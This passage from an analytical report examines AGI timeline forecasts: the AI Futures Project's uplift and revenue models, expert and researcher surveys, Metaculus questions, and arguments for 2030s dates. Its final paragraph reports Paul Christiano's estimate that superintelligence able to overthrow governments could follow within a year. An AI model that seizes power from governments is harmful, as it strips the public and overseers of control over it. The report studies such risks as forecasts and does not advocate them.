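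The five-month doubling time also rests largely on Anthropic employees' estimates of their own uplift. These rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about three and a half months because the model behind the later figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it again, to five, in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who suspect that growth is slower. But the two surveys are hard to compare, because the early figure is a median from some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but replies that a constant bias would still leave a real rise. That is true, but the bias may not have been constant, since almost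 everyone in the industry became more excited about coding agents during those months.

A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments: however much AI speeds up a programmer, the company still needs one, because a twentyfold speedup is useless with no programmer to speed up. A co-author replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speedup is a reasonable sign of how close AI is to doing all of it. This is convincing for work that AI already does in part, but less so for whatever remains at the end, such as deciding what to build, which may remain because AI is bad at it. The full model has a setting for the length of this tail of difficult tasks, but nobody has measured it yet.

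The other new method extrapolates revenue. So far the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess what that revenue would be when the automated coder arrives, then extend the trend to find when revenue would reach that level. Revenue is easy to observe, but a company can sell far more AI without getting any closer to replacing its programmers.

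All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak evidence, because he chose the numbers for each method himself and all three depend on the same projection of computing power and algorithms. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit that they may have been unconsciously biased and that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift figures.

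### From automated coding to AGI

An automated coder would not be AGI, because although it could run experiments quickly, someone would still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results meant. The AI Futures Project calls this skill *research taste*. Its next milestone is an AI whose research taste is as good as the best human researcher's, so that AI can do all AI research without people. Each improvement may then lead to another, since an AI with better taste learns more from each experiment and can use what it learns to build an AI with even better taste.

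Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for good ideas getting harder to find. In December 2025, using Lifland's numbers, the AI Futures Project found that better taste alone would not keep the loop accelerating in the median case, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. Growth in computing power adds speed in either case. Lifland himself estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

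These estimates are less certain than the date for automated coding, and Kokotajlo has said he trusts the model less here. He expects AI's research taste to improve considerably faster than Lifland expects. In April, this difference alone changed the estimated time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year under Kokotajlo's assumption to 1.75 years under Lifland's. In August, the AI Futures Project slowed this stage somewhat, after noticing that it had left out the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. Halstead points to unpublished results from a research group, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. However, the group used tasks with verifiable answers, on which AI usually looks best.

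The best public evidence on whether AI already speeds up research comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude succeeded at about 75% of difficult open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months before. Wiblin takes these figures seriously but points out that nearly all of them concern code, which is only one part of AI research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time, an AI that did all the coding instantly would at most double the researcher's speed. Greenblatt privately gave the authors an estimate of 1.7 for the uplift to AI research labour as a whole, much less than the factor of 4 that Anthropic's employees reported.

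Anthropic also tested something closer to research taste. It picked cases in which its researchers believed they had gone in the wrong direction, and Mythos suggested a better one in 64% of them. Admitted mistakes are easier to improve on, however, and where the researchers thought they had chosen well, Mythos's proposal was better only 20% of the time. AI systems judged the proposals, using information about how each direction had turned out. Even so, a model that improves on a good researcher's good decisions 20% of the time could be quite useful, provided someone can identify which of its proposals are better.

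If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than before. On the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of normal progress in three. The next two months of improvements, which led to Mythos 5, came at the old pace, although Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin's explanation is that Mythos was a much bigger model, perhaps five times the size of its predecessors, and that an increase in size gives a one-time jump in ability. Two months is too short a period to settle the matter, but it is evidence against the idea that Mythos had already doubled the speed of research, and it favours the smaller estimates of the speedup.

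Wiblin is cautious about the later stages mainly because computing power is limited. Even if Anthropic replaced its whole staff with AI, it would have the same number of chips for training and experiments. Its research team has already grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress. One researcher told him that shared code and better tools have cut some work from a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago to an afternoon now, yet the field as a whole has moved at a roughly constant pace. Wiblin thinks full automation might only double the rate of progress, or might multiply it by 10 or 20. AGI could therefore still take many more years even if the automated coder arrives on Kokotajlo's date.

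### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing its scenario *AI 2027*, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the time they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Many people nevertheless believe that the project predicted AGI for 2027 and then backed down. Several newspapers later compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from a new one, and so reported a bigger delay than had occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects these reports and gives both men's earlier medians. The April 2026 row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced that month.

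| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast back in 2025 mostly because it found faults in its own model. With Lifland's median numbers, the old model put a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model had ignored that each further gain in software takes more research than the last, and it also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Three other changes added about a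 year each: slower projected growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow.

This history supports Lifland's habit of adding time for mistakes that nobody has found yet. In April 2025 his model gave December 2028 for the harder milestone, but he put his own median in 2030 to allow for such mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He still adds time, though less, and also allows for a possible shortage of training data. In December 2025 his median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085.

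In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians for the automated coder earlier again, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a faster trend, and new models had kept to that trend. The AI Futures Project therefore cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Over about nine doublings, Kokotajlo's cut moves his forecast about 14 months earlier by the simple formula. He also lowered his required horizon from three years to one, which moves it another six months earlier. He based that second change on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6, which shows how much a quantitative forecast can still depend on one person's impression of a new product.

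Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In FutureSearch's comparison, everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, after a year in which several had moved later. Its author admits he feels he can guess the direction of his next update. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to do that, because a forecast should already include any change the forecaster can foresee.

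Kokotajlo's forecast has also changed quickly. In the distribution that Forethought published in March 2026, his median was 2030, and he gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving before the current presidential term ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after and 24% later. By August his median was November 2028, according to the reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's forecast page, which made the chance of AGI within the current term about even. His forecast had shifted toward 2028 and the years just after it. The same reader noted that his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 had slipped from 25% to 23%, and that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028.

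Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same data, but their forecasts remain years apart. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* pointed out that the forecasts had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". With Halstead's numbers, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80% because they felt too confident.

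The August forecasts are also all conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier ones were unclear about this, because some of the authors had allowed, at least in theory, for governments or companies to slow AI down, while others had assumed that nobody would. Someone who expects regulation, or a long pause after an accident, would therefore expect a later date than Kokotajlo's November 2028, even if they accept every number in his model.

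## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead are three people working on one model, while other organisations have collected estimates from hundreds or thousands of people. This evens out individual quirks but makes it harder to find out why anyone gave the date they did. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who publish at major AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on geopolitics). Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

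| Who answered | When | Milestone | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April and May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
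| LEAP superforecasters | April and May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | First "general" AI | 2032 |

In early December 2026 the researchers' answers are two years old, LEAP's are about seven months old and the Metaculus figures about four.

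### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

For its newest survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

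AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions in all four rounds. The table shows the years by which the respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance. The 2016 round's date for every occupation comes from a note on a prediction market, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*.

| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
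| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved only two years earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the forecast as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed since 2016. The date then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

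The biggest change in the forecasts came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in between. AI Impacts also widened its invitations in 2023 from two conferences to six venues, so part of the change may come from asking different people.

The year 2042 is when the average chance across respondents reaches 50%, not the median of 1,580 individual dates. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others for the chance by certain years. It then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Grace and colleagues report that the same method gave a 10% chance by 2027 in the 2023 round, so even then researchers collectively took an early arrival seriously.

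Two biases probably pull the result in opposite directions. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

The missing company researchers could matter a lot. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Academic AI researchers would presumably fall in between. Anthropic's staff see new models before anyone else, but they also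 chose to work at a company whose leaders expect powerful AI soon, and many of them would profit from it. The comparison shows that survey results depend heavily on who is asked, but it doesn't show which group is right.

The results were also published after a delay, and the researchers had answered eleven months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If their views kept changing as fast as they did between 2023 and 2024, a survey today would give a date well before 2042, but AI Impacts has no newer answers to check this against.

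### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts randomly assigns each survey respondent to estimate either when machines could perform every task or when they could perform every occupation. In 2023, the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar opinions, so almost all of the 69-year gap must come from the difference between the questions.

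Respondents also put the two dates in the wrong order, with the full automation of occupations two generations after the automation of every task. Grace originally meant "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation could count as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of occupations could not come later. It could come earlier, since people do some tasks that belong to no occupation.

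Only the question about every task assumed that science would continue undisrupted, but the 2023 figures show that this assumption can explain little of the gap between the two forecasts. Respondents gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037. They gave only a 10% chance that it could do every occupation by 2037. For the assumption alone to account for the drop from 30% to 10%, respondents would have to see about a two in three chance of a disruption severe enough to stop this progress within 14 years, and very few people believe it is that likely.

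A more likely explanation, though only a guess, is that the questions bring different things to mind. An AI researcher who reads "every task" may picture the kinds of task researchers use to test models. The other group has just answered questions about truck drivers and surgeons, so they may also think of a surgeon's manual skill, contact with patients and responsibility for mistakes. AI Impacts itself says it is unclear why the gap is so large. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz headed his discussion of the 2023 round "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

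The gap suggests that most respondents had no worked-out forecast. Someone with a model like the AI Futures Project's would have given roughly consistent dates for both milestones. People who have to name a year on the spot rely on cues in the question's wording. This includes experts, since knowing how to build a neural network doesn't mean knowing when networks will replace surgeons. Neither 2042 nor 2098 is therefore very reliable.

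Changes between rounds should be more reliable, since the wording stays the same, but even these conflict. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task moved two years earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 26 years later. Both dates have moved earlier only since 2022. Researchers now expect both milestones sooner than they did, which is probably the safest conclusion to draw from the series.

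In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, proposed combining the answers to the two questions. The first group gave an average chance of 50% by 2047. The second group's average for that year was between 10% and 50%, and about 15% if it rose evenly between the published points. Using the 15% estimate, the average of the two groups is about a third, compared with the headline figure of 50%.

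Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement. A fair objection is that averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't make either better founded. He was much more confident that AI Impacts should show the range of individual responses. A single average curve can look the same whether everyone is unsure or half the respondents are confident of an early date and the other half of a late one.

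### Whether researchers think current methods are enough

Other surveys of researchers have covered how AGI might come about instead of when. The best known was published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can believe this and still expect researchers to find what is missing within a few years, as Hassabis roughly does. The figure therefore doesn't show that AGI is far away, although sceptics often quoted it as evidence of that. In another survey of researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) reported a month later, 51% said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, but they weren't asked for a date.

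The AAAI figure is now mainly of historical interest because the survey predates most of the progress in coding agents. A newer poll suggests that the doubts have weakened but not disappeared, though the two used different questions. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Of those polled, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

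Cybernews also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4% of all respondents thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 18% must have held both views.

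Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and nothing suggests that this sample was random. Respondents needed only to have published or contributed to AI papers, which didn't have to be peer-reviewed. The poll can't replace a new AI Impacts survey, and its definition of AGI is much looser than "every task". But it does show that, under a loose enough definition, researchers disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

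### The LEAP panel

LEAP has an advantage over the AI Impacts surveys because the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly. In its first three rounds, the panel included 68 economists and 119 people who worked in AI policy, as well as computer scientists and people from the AI industry. The institute also put its questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It asked the AGI question in the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

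The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional "in every primarily non-physical occupation", measured against how those professionals performed in 2025. In each occupation, the system must do this on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" and cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" to run. Other accounts word this definition differently.

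The word "every" makes this a demanding test. An AI that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it fell short in one occupation. The 2025 baseline makes it somewhat easier, because the standard stays fixed even if people who work with AI become much better at their jobs.

A footnote to the same article defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition is stricter in one way, because top human performance is above the 90th percentile. It is looser in two others, because it requires "the vast majority" of all tasks rather than 90% of the tasks in every occupation, and it sets no limit on cost. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, so a writer who uses the footnote's definition is attaching the 2050 date to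 a different event.

The panel also forecast when its members would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. This makes the question possible to resolve, since no laboratory can test an AI in every occupation. But people may recognise AGI late, or be reluctant to do so at all, and the experts who judge it in 2050 may not be the ones who made the forecast.

The institute had already misreported the answers to a question of this type. In 2025 it asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the mistake.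 The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability.

The experts' quartiles for AGI, 2039 and 2065, probably understate how divided they are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who reported the first rounds, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

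The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the time horizon then kept doubling every four months, it would reach a full working year, Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder, in less than three years. The experts nevertheless put AGI at 2050, two decades after the date they gave for eight-hour tasks. They must expect the doubling to slow down, or think that even very long software tasks are a small part of meeting the definition of AGI. They have good reason to think the second, because the definition includes the word "every".

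The panel's experts also expect AI to change the world before it meets the definition of AGI. The institute asked them about the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average, the experts gave AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040, while their forecasts for AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039.

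The Richter question also shows how the panel's views have changed, because the institute had asked it nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Comparing only these people prevents newcomers from distorting the change, but it leaves out everyone who stopped answering, whose views may have been different. Most people's forecasts changed little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level.

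Superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts, moved their forecasts about twice as far and now give slightly earlier dates for AGI. This looks like a correction, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress even more than the experts had.

### Metaculus and its two questions

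Metaculus users give much earlier dates, partly because their questions have much less demanding criteria. Each of the two main questions requires a single system to meet four conditions, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out.

| Kind of test | "Weakly general" AI | First "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Convinces judges that it is human, as the Loebner Silver Prize required | Passes a two-hour test with judges who try to expose it and can send images and audio |
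| Knowledge | Scores at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
| Technical skill | Reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Solves at least 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

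The Winograd questions are multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on ordinary knowledge of the world, for example whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big when one won't fit in the other. Metaculus requires that the system be "unified" to prevent a developer from combining four specialised programs. The system should, for example, be able to explain its exam answers or identify objects while it plays the game.

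An older version of the weaker question called the milestone "artificial general intelligence" and required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. This would be hard to show for a model trained on much of the internet. Later copies omit the condition and call the milestone "weakly general". The new name is sensible, because a system that met these four conditions could still be useless in most jobs.

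For the stronger question, the median forecast in 2020 was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By December 2024, the median was 2031. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a slightly later date, October 2032.

The forecast date for Metaculus' weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has also moved later. It was 18 October 2025 when somebody opened a market on whether that forecast would come true. An undated copy of the question, with 1,516 forecasters, shows a median of 12 November 2027. By July 2026 the median was 23 August 2028.

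The median forecast could easily move later even while models improved, partly because of arithmetic. In the undated copy, forecasters gave a 25% chance by 12 December 2025, 50% by November 2027 and 75% by June 2032. When December 2025 passed without a qualifying system, only the remaining 75% of the distribution still applied. Its midpoint was where the old chance reached 62.5%, halfway between 50% and 75%. If the chance rose evenly between those two dates, the new median would be March 2030. Someone who had learned only that the event hadn't happened yet should therefore have moved their forecast more than two years later. The actual median moved by only nine months, which suggests that better models offset most of the delay.

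The other reason is the conditions. The academic Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as reportedly met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), leaving only the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Companies gain little by teaching a leading model to explore the game under Metaculus's rules, so this condition could stay unmet for years while models improve at what their customers want.

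Mollick's count is also generous because he credits GPT-3 with the Winograd questions, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the conversation, whereas Metaculus requires one system to pass all four tests. A newer model could probably match GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the two written tests, but it is less certain to pass the conversation test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called that test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. A judge who knows where language models go wrong is much harder to fool than a casual one.

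Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who choose their own questions. They are probably more interested in AI than most people, which may make them both better informed and inclined to expect AGI sooner. Those who lose interest can leave old forecasts in place, so the median on the weaker question, which has about 1,800 forecasters, can be out of date even though Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight.

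Prediction markets give traders a reason to keep their estimates current, but a vague contract makes the price hard to interpret. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market, opened when the Metaculus median was October 2025. It would pay out if the Metaculus milestone had been achieved by the end of 2025 and this "is agreed upon by industry experts". An undated copy shows a price of 29%. One trader was betting against it because of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because the contract didn't say which experts had to agree and people in the industry were biased. The price could therefore reflect doubts about the technology in general, the Atari requirement or the experts' judgment.

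## The case for the 2030s or later

Surveys and prediction markets record when people expect AGI but few of their reasons. Most informed people who expect it in the 2030s or 2040s accept that AI is improving quickly, but doubt that the improvement will extend to everything AGI requires or continue at the present rate.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a late date in a conversation with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast of 27 November 2026. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will yield AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

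They were discussing a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Progress becomes explosive only if this loop improves efficiency by many orders of magnitude before it stalls, and Erdil said it might then fit ten years of progress into six months. He considers this possible but thinks the evidence is too thin to make it likely. In the conversation, he put the chance at "10-20%" over the next three years, which is slightly more cautious than Patel's summary because the period is almost a year longer.

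Kokotajlo said AI was slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027, but that it might take until 2028 or 2029. Patel's summary, that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, is a stronger claim. Kokotajlo has still moved his forecast earlier since August, mainly because of a new METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In a response quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project said all its forecasters now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

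Erdil's date has moved further. When Patel interviewed him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu in the spring of 2025, the opening chapter was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". That would be the mid-2050s, about 15 years later than his current median, although the two forecasts may not refer to the same milestone.

Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These are bold predictions from someone with a median of 2040, and they suggest that he considers such skills far from the ability to do every job. An AI that could beat any game on Steam would very probably also beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game that was still the obstacle to Metaculus's weaker milestone in February.

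The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected. Neither considers the gap between their probabilities huge, and both think even the lower probability is high enough that society needs a workable plan. Both also want the United States to stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty on superintelligence. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

### Wiblin's four questions

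In July 2026, Wiblin named four uncertainties that he thinks divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. The table lists them, adapted from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*.

| Question | Answer that favours the next few years | Answer that favours the 2030s or later |
|---|---|---|
| How many skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people? | Strong coding and passable research, from many fast copies | Everything an AI company's staff can do, including the insights of its best researchers |
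| Do current models lack an essential ability that is hard to train? | No | Yes, perhaps learning from few examples or original insight |
| How much does training on checkable tasks improve messy work? | A great deal | Little |
| How much faster does AI improve once AI does the research? | Ten or twenty times | About twice, because chips set the pace |

In July, Wiblin thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but he saw a very real chance of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s. His expected date for AGI had moved about a year earlier during the first half of 2026.

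### Abilities that current models lack

A new employee learns from mistakes and is much more useful after six months. Today's models lack this kind of learning, which Hassabis counts among the main unsolved problems, yet he still expects AGI within a few years. He has moved from running Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. His view shows that a missing ability implies a late date only if it is also very hard to add.

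Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has long argued that a model trained mainly to predict text doesn't acquire a proper internal model of how the physical world works, and that making it larger won't help. If he is right, researchers need a different kind of system, and today's trends in benchmark scores are a poor guide to when they will build it.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, gave the most quoted estimate of this kind. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. His second statement was about programming, so it doesn't establish how long he now thinks agents will need to master other jobs.

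The events of those two months are good evidence against the argument from missing abilities. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or on models of the world. Companies had trained better models with more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time, an improvement that can look to a user like a new ability.

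The objection that AI lacks original insight has also become weaker. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Wiblin was impressed but barely changed his forecast, because the model had methodically tried every way of attacking the conjecture until one worked, using ideas already in the literature. He would have given more weight to a sudden flash of insight, since companies don't directly train models to have those.

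In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Before the proof, a speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* had said only that such a result within five years would not be very surprising.

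The claim that AI can't produce important original research is now hard to defend. A narrower doubt is whether this ability extends to areas such as business strategy or theories of history, where a computer can't check the result as it can check a proof. Even in mathematics, people disagree about how far AI can develop new theory rather than solve problems others have posed. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* mentions an OpenAI paper that may have developed new theory, but critics dispute what it should have cited.

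Kokotajlo replies more generally that he expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI is doing AI research. On this view, current models don't need every ability themselves as long as they can help build models that have them. Patel (2026) comes to a similar position in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, where he expects superintelligence by 2030. He expects this even though he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and still thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

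### From checkable tasks to messy ones

Wiblin's third question is how much AI improves at other work when it is trained on work that a computer can check. If it improves very little, AI could become a superhuman programmer and still be a mediocre manager of a small business.

Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, Wiblin knew of no published evidence on how large this effect is, though he suspected that the companies had some. Researchers have no common scale for messy and clean tasks, so nobody can tell whether AI's performance on messy tasks is catching up with its performance on clean ones. AI systems still manage shops and cafés badly, which is the only evidence from the first half of 2026 that Wiblin counts in favour of a later date.

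Patel used to consider the lack of suitable training data a major obstacle. In his introduction to *Ryan Greenblatt*, he says he thought computing power and data from human experts would hold back AI's attempts to improve itself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* quotes him asking how an AI could learn to do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs could do "without the relevant world data". Models became good at programming because companies gave them programming environments to practise in, but no company has an environment in which a model can negotiate thousands of peace treaties and see how each one turns out.

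In an earlier Epoch AI podcast with Matthew Barnett, Erdil thought AI would need 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* traces their disagreement to whether the ability to act independently in the world is much harder to build than specialised intelligence.

Someone could accept all of this and still expect AGI soon, because an AI can improve itself if it is good at AI research, even without Kissinger's skills. Many results in AI research are measurable, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error. Companies can therefore train AI on research directly, even if those skills don't carry over to anything else, and the resulting systems may find ways to learn the other skills.

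Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, expects something like this. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows AI down.

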